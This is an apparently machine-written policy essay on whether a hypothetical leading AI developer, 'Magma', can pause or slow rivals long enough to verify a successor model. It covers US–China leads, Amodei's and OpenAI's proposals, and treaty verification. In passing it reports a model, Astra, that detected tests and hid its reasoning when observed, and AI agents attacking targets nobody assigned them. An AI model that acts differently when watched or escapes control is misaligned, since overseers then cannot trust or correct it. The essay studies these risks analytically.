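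A government can force one company to stop while its competitors continue, as the US government did in June when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Zvi says in *AI #173* that the alleged way around Fable's safeguards amounted to asking it to fix insecure code, and that two other available models easily found the same faults. If so, shutting down Fable for about three weeks did little to keep this capability from attackers.

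### "If we stop, someone less careful goes first"

Amodei's first objection to a general pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. A company can make a similar argument about its domestic competitors. Magma could argue that if it stops, its rivals will carry on and a less careful one will overtake it. Magma would then lose the chance to use its lead to make AI safer.

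The events of 2026 support the claim that rivals would carry on, at least through a short and partial pause, but they are weaker evidence about a long one. If Magma stopped all work on more capable AI for three months, invited outsiders to confirm that it had stopped, and published evidence of the danger, competitors and governments might take the warning seriously. But it probably couldn't do this twice. If it resumed with nothing to show, people would pay less attention to its next warning, so it should save a pause like this for a danger it can demonstrate.

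If Magma pauses for less time than its slack, its lead shrinks but no rival overtakes it. Rodriguez points out that the same pause will set Magma back further once a competitor's AIs can do all of its research. If research moved three times as fast as it does now, a competitor would use a six-week pause to make progress that takes 18 weeks at today's pace, which is more than any of the three recent leads between top American companies. The argument against stopping therefore gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

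The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the rival will be less careful. Every leading company can believe this about the others, but at most one can be right. In August, OpenAI thought it needed a pause and Anthropic thought its own safeguards made one unnecessary, but it isn't obvious from this which company was less careful.

Magma also has to compare its rival with how Magma itself would actually behave in a race, which may be worse than it intends. Rodriguez gives the example of Astra, which OpenAI released even though safety testers had told the company they couldn't establish whether it was safe. The testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading.

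The difference in care matters only if alignment is hard enough for a careless developer to fail but easy enough for a careful one to succeed. If alignment is easy once powerful AIs can help, almost any leader will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If it is so hard that nobody can do it in the time available, Magma will fail too. The range between these cases could be wide, and Magma's problem may well fall within it, but people who use this argument should say why they think it does.

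Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence on other companies' safety practices than a follower does, but admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. If he is right about the practices, Magma would have to improve on them a great deal before the influence it gained by leading could justify racing.

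Magma could instead accept being overtaken, move its staff to safety research and share the results. Suppose it raises safety from 10% to 60% of its budget, but the budget then shrinks by 30% a year, whereas staying in the race would have kept safety at 10% of a budget that doubled every year. Magma would spend more on safety under this plan for about 20 months, and less after that. The plan therefore looks best to people who expect the critical period to come soon.

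Magma would also have problems that money can't solve. Its researchers would study weaker models than the ones that worry them, unless the new leader gave them access to its models. The leader might also ignore their results, especially if using them meant slowing down. On the other hand, the remaining companies would have one less rival to fear and couldn't copy work that Magma hadn't released.

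The argument is a good reason for Magma not to stop for 12 months when a reckless rival is two months behind, unless Magma thinks the rival will use its safety research. But Magma could still use its two-month lead for safety work, and the argument is a poor reason to refuse. A company that gives this reason for never pausing is putting its lead above all else, even though a careful company was supposed to be in front because it would use that position carefully.

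### If the United States slowed down without China

A country's lead can last longer than a company's, because a government can slow all the companies under its authority at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States may do well to start with domestic rules, although the group's scenario begins with an international agreement.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down alone. It concluded that if the government limited what goes into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. It also concluded that if companies kept building new models but waited longer to release them, the United States would probably keep its lead and might lengthen it.

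#### Limits on computing power

A country could arguably accept limits on its computing power without falling too far behind, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A country that gives up half its computing power therefore loses much less than half its progress. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and that Chinese developers win back half of that by copying, which gives a rough basis for calculating the loss.

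Each halving of American computing power sets American developers back about 3.25 months. The effect on their lead depends on whether copying saves Chinese developers a fixed 6.5 months or half of whatever the lead would otherwise be.

| American computing power | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying saves 6.5 months | Lead if copying halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
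| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for a moderate limit in either case, but whether it holds for a severe one depends on something nobody has measured. The table also shows where the lead would eventually settle if China's computing power stayed the same. If that computing power doubled while the American limit stayed fixed, the United States would move down another row in the table.

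A bigger difficulty is that halving computing power delays American AI by only about 3.25 months on these figures, which is why it shortens the lead so little. Magma needed four more months to finish its verification. If China doesn't slow down at all, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, so the policy gives the United States no more time than any other way of using up its lead.

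The trade-off could be better than that if Chinese developers rely on copying American ones. In the last column, halving American computing power delays American AI by 3.25 months but shortens the lead by only 1.6 months, because Chinese developers have less to copy and slow down too. So the case for acting alone depends much more on how much of China's speed comes from following the United States than on how large the American lead is today.

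Limits on automated AI research could be riskier. ChinaTalk estimates that the best American models, including unreleased ones, are nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If that's right, and the United States kept to the present pace while AI tripled the pace of Chinese research, China would catch up in four and a half months. This wouldn't happen at once, because China would first need AIs capable of that speedup and enough chips to run them. But Washington would need to know when the speedup was starting, which is hard to see from outside a company.

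#### Delayed releases

ChinaTalk's second policy is to delay releases, because Chinese developers can't easily copy a model they can't use. Suppose American companies have a true lead of nine months and release their models two months after finishing them. The newest American model on sale is then seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the companies held each model for six months longer, the newest one on sale would be only one month ahead. Chinese developers would have little to learn from it and would progress more slowly, so the true lead might grow.

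This is plausible for copying done through purchased access, but holding models back does nothing about stolen files or ideas that spread through papers and conversation. Copying also helps with some stages of development more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against copying mainly affect the later stage of training, when developers improve an existing model for particular tasks. The first stage, which gives a new model its basic abilities, depends more on computing power. Holding models back might therefore slow China's frequent updates more than its next generation of models.

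The more serious weakness for the correction window is that American companies would keep making their AI more capable and using it internally. A delay gives testers more time and keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities and so isn't pacing. The delay would help Magma only if combined with a limit on internal use, such as a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

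The policy could also be hard to keep up politically. Soon after it began, the best American model on sale would look barely better than the best Chinese one, even if the true lead hadn't changed. Officials who couldn't see the unreleased models might conclude that the United States was losing and end the delay.

#### What new American restrictions may reveal

Chinese developers are already losing some access to American models and chips, which partly tests ChinaTalk's reasoning. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' defences against copying, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing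 power abroad.

This fits the view that Chinese AI depends heavily on American AI, but the accounts come from anonymous sources and the restrictions overlap, so we can't tell how much each one matters. Moonshot denies that copying explains the performance of its latest model. Zhipu released a smaller model instead, and says its new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

The chip restrictions could let American companies slow down while losing less of their advantage over China. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, citing the Institute for Progress, reports that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. If China lost both, its supply would fall by about 45%, and American companies could give up the same share of theirs without reducing their advantage.

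China is unlikely to lose all of this computing power, or to lose it permanently. The new American rule covers rented computing power, and some operators have until February 2027 to get permission to continue. Large Chinese technology companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find new places to rent. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. If it can, the United States will have less time than these figures suggest.

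#### Whether a lead would ever be large enough

Some people doubt that China would race ahead even if it caught up. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and he is especially sceptical that China would push the frontier much further. Once a follower catches up, it has no leader to copy. If the United States stopped completely with a true lead of nine months, and losing new American models cut China's pace by a quarter, China would take 12 months to reach the level where the Americans stopped. That would give Magma just enough time to verify its successor, provided that nobody stole it.

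But the US government would have to be willing to use up the whole lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be before it could slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She also thinks this attitude comes more from anxiety about losing than from measurements of Chinese AI. If she is right, a longer lead won't by itself persuade the government to slow down, because officials will keep wanting a longer one.

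## Whether the strategy needs an agreement among rivals

If no lead is ever big enough for a government to feel comfortable, a developer that needs more time has to get it by agreement with its rivals. Many people who build AI now say something similar. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the SmarterX blog, the signatories wanted Washington to back international work on technology and institutions that could control the pace of automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down later rather than for a slowdown now.

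By September some insiders sounded more urgent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling it absurd to race ahead at all costs once you understand the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

### When the leader can't finish alone

The bridging strategy doesn't always need an agreement. If the leader can verify its successor within its slack, it can finish alone. If verification takes longer, something has to constrain rivals. That could be an agreement, a law, a shortage of chips, or sabotage, though sabotage risks starting a war.

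Magma needs 12 months to verify its successor and is about four months ahead of its rival. In month eight, the rival will build a system that nobody can correct. To finish verification before the rival builds it, Magma needs to gain at least four months by delaying the rival, shortening verification, or both. To stay ahead the whole time, it needs to gain eight months.

The measure also has to take effect soon enough. Freedom Bunker reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself when told to. If he is right, a treaty that takes effect in 2030 may be too late to help.

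### Sharing safety methods

Magma could publish its safety methods without anyone's permission, but this would speed up its own verification only if other companies published theirs too. Suppose Magma needs 12 months, eight to develop the methods and four to apply them to its own successor. A rival can help develop the methods but not apply them, because each company has a different model. If the two companies divided the development work perfectly, it would take four months, and Magma would finish in month eight with no time to spare. If they saved only two months, Magma would finish in month ten, which would be too late.

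Sharing safety methods might also delay the point at which a rival loses control of its AI, because better monitoring could let it keep control of more capable systems. But some safety methods could speed up the rival's AI development, because an AI that follows instructions more reliably is also a better research assistant.

Amodei hopes that companies will adopt one another's good practices, in what he calls a race to the top. Commercial secrecy makes this harder. Zvi observes that companies that promised outside evaluators the same access as employees haven't fully provided it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. They will probably share even less with their competitors.

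### Promises without a law

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets that nobody had assigned them. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

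Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Even one year would be three times as long as Magma needs.

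He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the direction correct.

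The two careful companies described earlier each rushed because neither could see the other's schedule. Evaluators inside both companies would help because they could confirm to each that the other had stopped, though evaluators don't slow anything down themselves.

Companies can make promises quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and sets no limit on capability, so a company could keep every promise in it and still overtake Magma as soon as it would have without the accord.

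Amodei welcomed the accord but, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments. This matters most if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company then gains by breaking its word. In a stag hunt, where companies prefer to hold back as long as others do, voluntary promises and good evaluators might be enough.

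The companies may not be free to promise much more. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law, even if they do it for safety.

### A law on the pace of AI

In November Amodei proposed that Congress make such commitments compulsory. His outline has five principles:

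- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress on safeguards.

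The first three would mostly tell regulators what was happening. Zvi doubts regulators would learn enough, because a company could probably game a risk report if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

The waiting period could delay rivals directly. It limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the statistician and AI critic Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models will be enough for AI to escape control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by 84 days, if no progress happened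 during the waits.

Researchers would still make some progress, because they could keep using the previous model. The table shows the total delay over six generations. Its second row is for new models that would double the speed of research, and its third is for models that would make research only 20% faster.

| Progress during each wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
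| None (Häggström's assumption) | 2.8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Half the speed the new model would allow | 1.4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Five-sixths of the speed the new model would allow | 0.5 months | 2 months | 3 months |

If new models double the speed of research, a 60-day wait for each of six generations would give Magma the four months it needs. But Magma's rival is only eight months from the danger and may train just two new models in that time. Two 90-day waits would delay the rival by three months, slightly less than Magma needs. Magma would therefore need a qualified agency to extend the waiting period substantially, which Amodei's proposal would allow.

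Another advantage of the wait is that it covers only research that makes future models more capable, so Magma could use its newest model for safety work from the first day. The law would therefore delay the rival without slowing verification, as long as companies didn't relabel capability research as safety research.

#### Rivals outside American law

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose the nearest one is nine months behind Magma and, after catching up, would need two more months to build a system that nobody can correct. Even if the law stopped every American rival, the window would still close in month 11, a month before Magma finished. Some further measure would have to delay the Chinese developer by a month.

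Amodei wants Congress to provide this delay through export controls. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and act against theft and distillation. Slowing American companies would also leave Chinese ones with less to copy. The combination might well give Magma its last month, but it would not allow enough time for a verification that took three years.

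#### Whether Congress would act in time

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, can veto bills until January 2029. Until then, a law on the pace of AI development needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. That leaves very little time before the end of 2028, and regulators would also need months to hire staff and write rules.

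The bills under discussion are weaker than Amodei's principles. In autumn 2026 Anthropic itself circulated a draft under which a judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask the judge to act. This test may suit a model that is about to help someone make a biological weapon, but it is a poor fit for an unverified successor, because nobody can show whether such a system is dangerous. A rival bill, the House FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

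Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei's earlier plan for Congress to begin with transparency rules and use what it learned to write stricter ones. It called this dangerously naive for someone who thought powerful AI was one or two years away. Amodei has since asked for much stronger rules, but the criticism still applies to how long they would take. US states could act sooner, and he wants any federal law to leave them free to go further.

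#### Protection for the companies already in front

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that only companies with large legal teams can afford such rules, so the leaders would write them and shut out newcomers. Another critic accused Anthropic of using the law to make its competitors wait for it. They have a point, because the top American companies are often only a few months apart, and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could decide which of them leads.

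Anthropic tried to spare small companies in its June proposal. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits could exempt a dangerous developer. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. Anthropic proposes reviewing the limits every year and eventually basing them on capability. A rule based on capability would cover such a developer, but it would also bring back the burden on small companies.

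### A limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI would raise these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its AI.

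In principle, this would help Magma more than a waiting period, which only makes rivals arrive later. If every developer stopped at a level where people could still correct AI, the correction window wouldn't close, and Magma could take 12 months, or 36, to verify its successor.

However, OpenAI does not propose lifting the limits once an AI is trustworthy. It warns that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. People who accept the bridging strategy expect to eventually stop correcting AI and trust it instead. Under OpenAI's limits, that change might never happen, or might happen only after society had decided how far AI should go.

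To enforce a limit, someone has to measure capability. OpenAI suggests starting with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

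Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers already track something like it during training. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki admits it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculates them with internal code that outsiders can't check. A rival could keep its model's perplexity at the permitted level, run the model ten times longer on each problem, and produce a much more dangerous system.

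OpenAI recommends other tests alongside perplexity for this reason. It doesn't say who would run them or who would stop a company that exceeded the limit. Amodei's fifth principle would give the authorities the power to stop such a company, so the two proposals complement each other fairly well. But until somebody chooses a level, a test and an enforcer, OpenAI's limits won't delay any rival.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

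On September 25, 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its own statement, China calls the latter simply an AI dialogue. The two countries planned their next exchange by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

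Neither government agreed to slow down, so the talks don't yet change Magma's deadline. But if an AI that had escaped from a Chinese company attacked American computers, Beijing could use an incident channel to warn Washington before anyone mistook the attack for an act of war. Officials could also use the dialogue to negotiate a stronger agreement. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested using global talks to discuss a speed limit on self-improving AI.

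Amodei wants the United States to seek this cooperation while keeping its export controls. The controls give China a reason to negotiate, since it could ask for chips in return. They also make it easier for Chinese officials to believe that the talk of safety is meant to hold their country back.

### How each side could check the other

Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June. Scientific American reports that the company mentioned treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said that the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. In the article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't think Anthropic meant it as a genuine call to slow down.

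Checking compliance with an AI agreement is harder than counting missiles, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a chatbot or do safety research. But training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, and only a few factories make them, which an agreement could use in several ways.

Both sides could start by declaring their chips and data centres. Inspectors would compare the declarations with factory and sales records, then visit the data centres to count the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and give off a lot of heat, which satellites can detect. Each new chip could have a serial number so that inspectors could track it from the factory to the building where it is installed.

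Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. A developer could keep records of each training run and let inspectors repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it on trusted machines. If the results didn't match the records, the developer would have to explain the difference. Devices on the network cables could show whether thousands of chips were working together, as they do in a large training run. Staff could report violations privately, which matters because a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips.

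Companies and armies wouldn't want foreigners to see their models. Inspectors would need equipment that could check whether a developer was obeying the rules without exposing its secrets, and both sides would have to trust that equipment. Engineers haven't yet shown that a complete system of this kind works at the scale of a frontier data centre.

#### How long checking would take to set up

The missile treaty that Anthropic seems to have had in mind gives some idea of the timing. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and, after interruptions, signed a treaty in December 1987. It came into force the following June. Inspections started within weeks, about seven months after the signing, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

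For AI, declarations and visits to known data centres could probably begin within months of a deal. Secure monitoring equipment would take longer, perhaps years if it had to be built into the chips, because manufacturers would have to design and produce new ones. If Magma's government started negotiating on the day Magma began its verification, the full system would almost certainly not be ready until after month eight.

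A complete stop would be easier to check than a slowdown, because an idle data centre uses much less power than a busy one. Two governments in a hurry could switch off their largest data centres and monitor each other with satellites and a few inspectors. But Magma needs some of the chips in those data centres to verify its successor, and customers need others, so the governments would have to leave some data centres running and inspectors would have to check what those were doing.

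#### Secret projects

Smuggling already supplies a significant part of China's computing power, so some chips would surely be missing from the declarations. How much this matters depends on how long the agreement has to last. Suppose a country hides a twentieth of the chips needed to train today's best model. If training keeps getting ten times as efficient each year, the secret project could train an equally good model after about 16 months. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under an agreement, so the project might need longer.

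That pace is too slow to ruin an agreement that only has to give Magma four extra months, but more than fast enough to ruin one that has to last ten years, so a long agreement needs far better inspections than a short one. A government that already has a copy of the best model is also more dangerous, because its secret project could start improving that model at once.

Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, told Das that people who think they can control the speed of AI are deluding themselves. He may be right about ideas, which spread no matter what governments do. Governments have more control over chips, at least while dangerous models need so many of them.

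### Plan A and the delay to 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most ambitious proposal here that still ends with superintelligence. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. AI becomes a leading issue in an American presidential campaign, and both candidates propose increasingly dramatic ideas. Governments then negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and each side checks that the other is complying.

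Ten years would give Magma 30 times the four months it needs. Researchers could pause at several levels of capability, study what their AIs had done until they understood it, and start again if a successor failed its tests. The plan would also shorten verification if governments and companies pooled their safety research, though nobody knows by how much.

An agreement could easily come too late, and even the scenario gives it at most a 15% chance of happening. One reader commented on the announcement that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. In the reader's experience, most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. A frightening accident could change that quickly, as long as it wasn't so bad that it left no time to correct AI.

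#### What happens if the agreement collapses

An agreement that holds AI back for years could cause a sudden jump in capability if it fails. Suppose it freezes progress for two years while the number of AI chips doubles each year and researchers make training three times as efficient each year. Developers would then have four times as many chips and nine times the training efficiency, equivalent to 36 times the computing power. If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, they could make about 17 months of progress almost at once.

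Limits on chip production or efficiency research would reduce the jump, though limits on research are very hard to check. The danger also depends on when the agreement collapses. If Magma had already verified a successor, it would have trustworthy AIs to help it respond. If the agreement failed in month ten of Magma's 12 months of verification, Magma might be worse off than if it had raced. This is a good reason to do the slowest safety work first and not to assume that a ten-year agreement will last ten years.

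#### Who would control the AI

Le Pogam, a reader of Plan A, says that Amodei thinks hard about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the US government to take over the AI companies, because it has the legal powers to do so and the companies are unpopular. An agreement between two governments could leave them in control of the only advanced AI in the world, which would help a leader who wanted to stay in power.

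A race has this problem too, because the winner could end up with more power than any government has now. But an agreement can divide the power in advance. Inspectors could answer to several countries, more than one company could keep working at the permitted level, and courts could review orders to stop. These safeguards would make the agreement slower to negotiate, and a government in a hurry might leave them out.

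### Stopping with no end date

Häggström thinks Amodei's whole approach is too timid. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever their competitors do. He imagines someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says the sensible thing is to stop the car. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, but after reading the November essay he changed the figure to 85.

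Some politicians want to make everyone stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence.

A worldwide halt would keep the correction window open while it lasted. It would also change the strategy, because people might never need a trustworthy successor. If they still wanted one, they would have to verify it using AIs no better than those they had when they stopped, which could take much longer. Compliance with the halt would be simple to check at first but harder every year, because as training became more efficient, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. After a decade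 or two, that might require very intrusive surveillance.

By itself, the American bill would leave China free to continue. Like Amodei's law, it would move Magma's deadline to month 11 at best, unless other countries passed similar bans.

#### The benefits people would lose

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A long halt would lead to more deaths like this, and Bostrom's simplest model can be used to estimate the loss, though it counts only people alive today.

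In that model, about 22% of them would die during a ten-year delay. Even a delay that removed all the danger would be worthwhile for them only if launching at once carried a risk of more than about 21%. By Lifland's estimates, the delay is easily worthwhile. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% in a race and 28% under Plan A. Assuming a takeover would kill everyone, the average person has an expected 350 more years of life in a race and about 790 under Plan A.

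A permanent halt would leave people with the 40 years they can expect to live without superintelligence. By this measure, it would be better than an immediate launch only if the launch had at least a 97% chance of killing everyone. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays. Amodei's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban, weaker against Plan A, and very weak against a four-month delay.

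In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people keep most of the benefits of AI during the delay. In the scenario's economic model, average real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, despite the limits. That is an extraordinary forecast, but AI at a level people can still correct could presumably do a good deal of medical research.

### The case that no agreement is needed

Some people think such an agreement is unnecessary. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. On this view, the time for correcting AI isn't about to run out. The paper also argues that drastic measures could do more harm than good, and that governments should concentrate on making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

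The attack on Hugging Face and the recent speed-up in AI research count against the more relaxed version of this view. But people found and stopped the agents behind the attack, so someone who expects progress to run into practical obstacles could reasonably see the incident as an example of correction working.

Others take the danger seriously but expect the leader to have enough time without an agreement. In our example, Magma would have to cut verification from 12 months to four, which AI help might make possible. In an article on Noahpinion, the Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. If AIs can do this across most safety research, four months could be plenty. But the experiment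 used a problem with a measurable result, and the hardest part of verification is judging work that nobody knows how to measure.

The same AIs also help the rival. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from AI doing AI research. If rivals speed up in the same way, Magma's slack shrinks even as its safety work gets faster.

The strategy could also work without an agreement among rivals if the safety tax, the competitive disadvantage of building AI safely, were close to zero. Rivals would then use the safest method too, and it wouldn't matter much who built advanced AI first. This could happen if a simple training method reliably prevented scheming and people could tell that it had. Developers would adopt such a method once it was published, without a treaty. There would still need to be a rule for any developer who refused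 even such an easy precaution, but most companies would have little reason to oppose it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader can verify its successor within its slack and, independently, a 30% chance that the safety tax is low enough for rivals to build safely anyway. There is then a 51% chance that at least one of these is true, and a 49% chance that the strategy needs something to bind rivals. Nobody is likely to know which case holds until verification is well under way. Magma might discover in month six that it needs the full 12 months, when it has only two months left to arrange an agreement whose checks would take at least seven months to start.

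Governments could prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. They could count chips, test monitoring equipment and agree on what evidence would trigger a pause. If Magma then finished within its slack, the governments would have wasted some money and the time of a few hundred inspectors.
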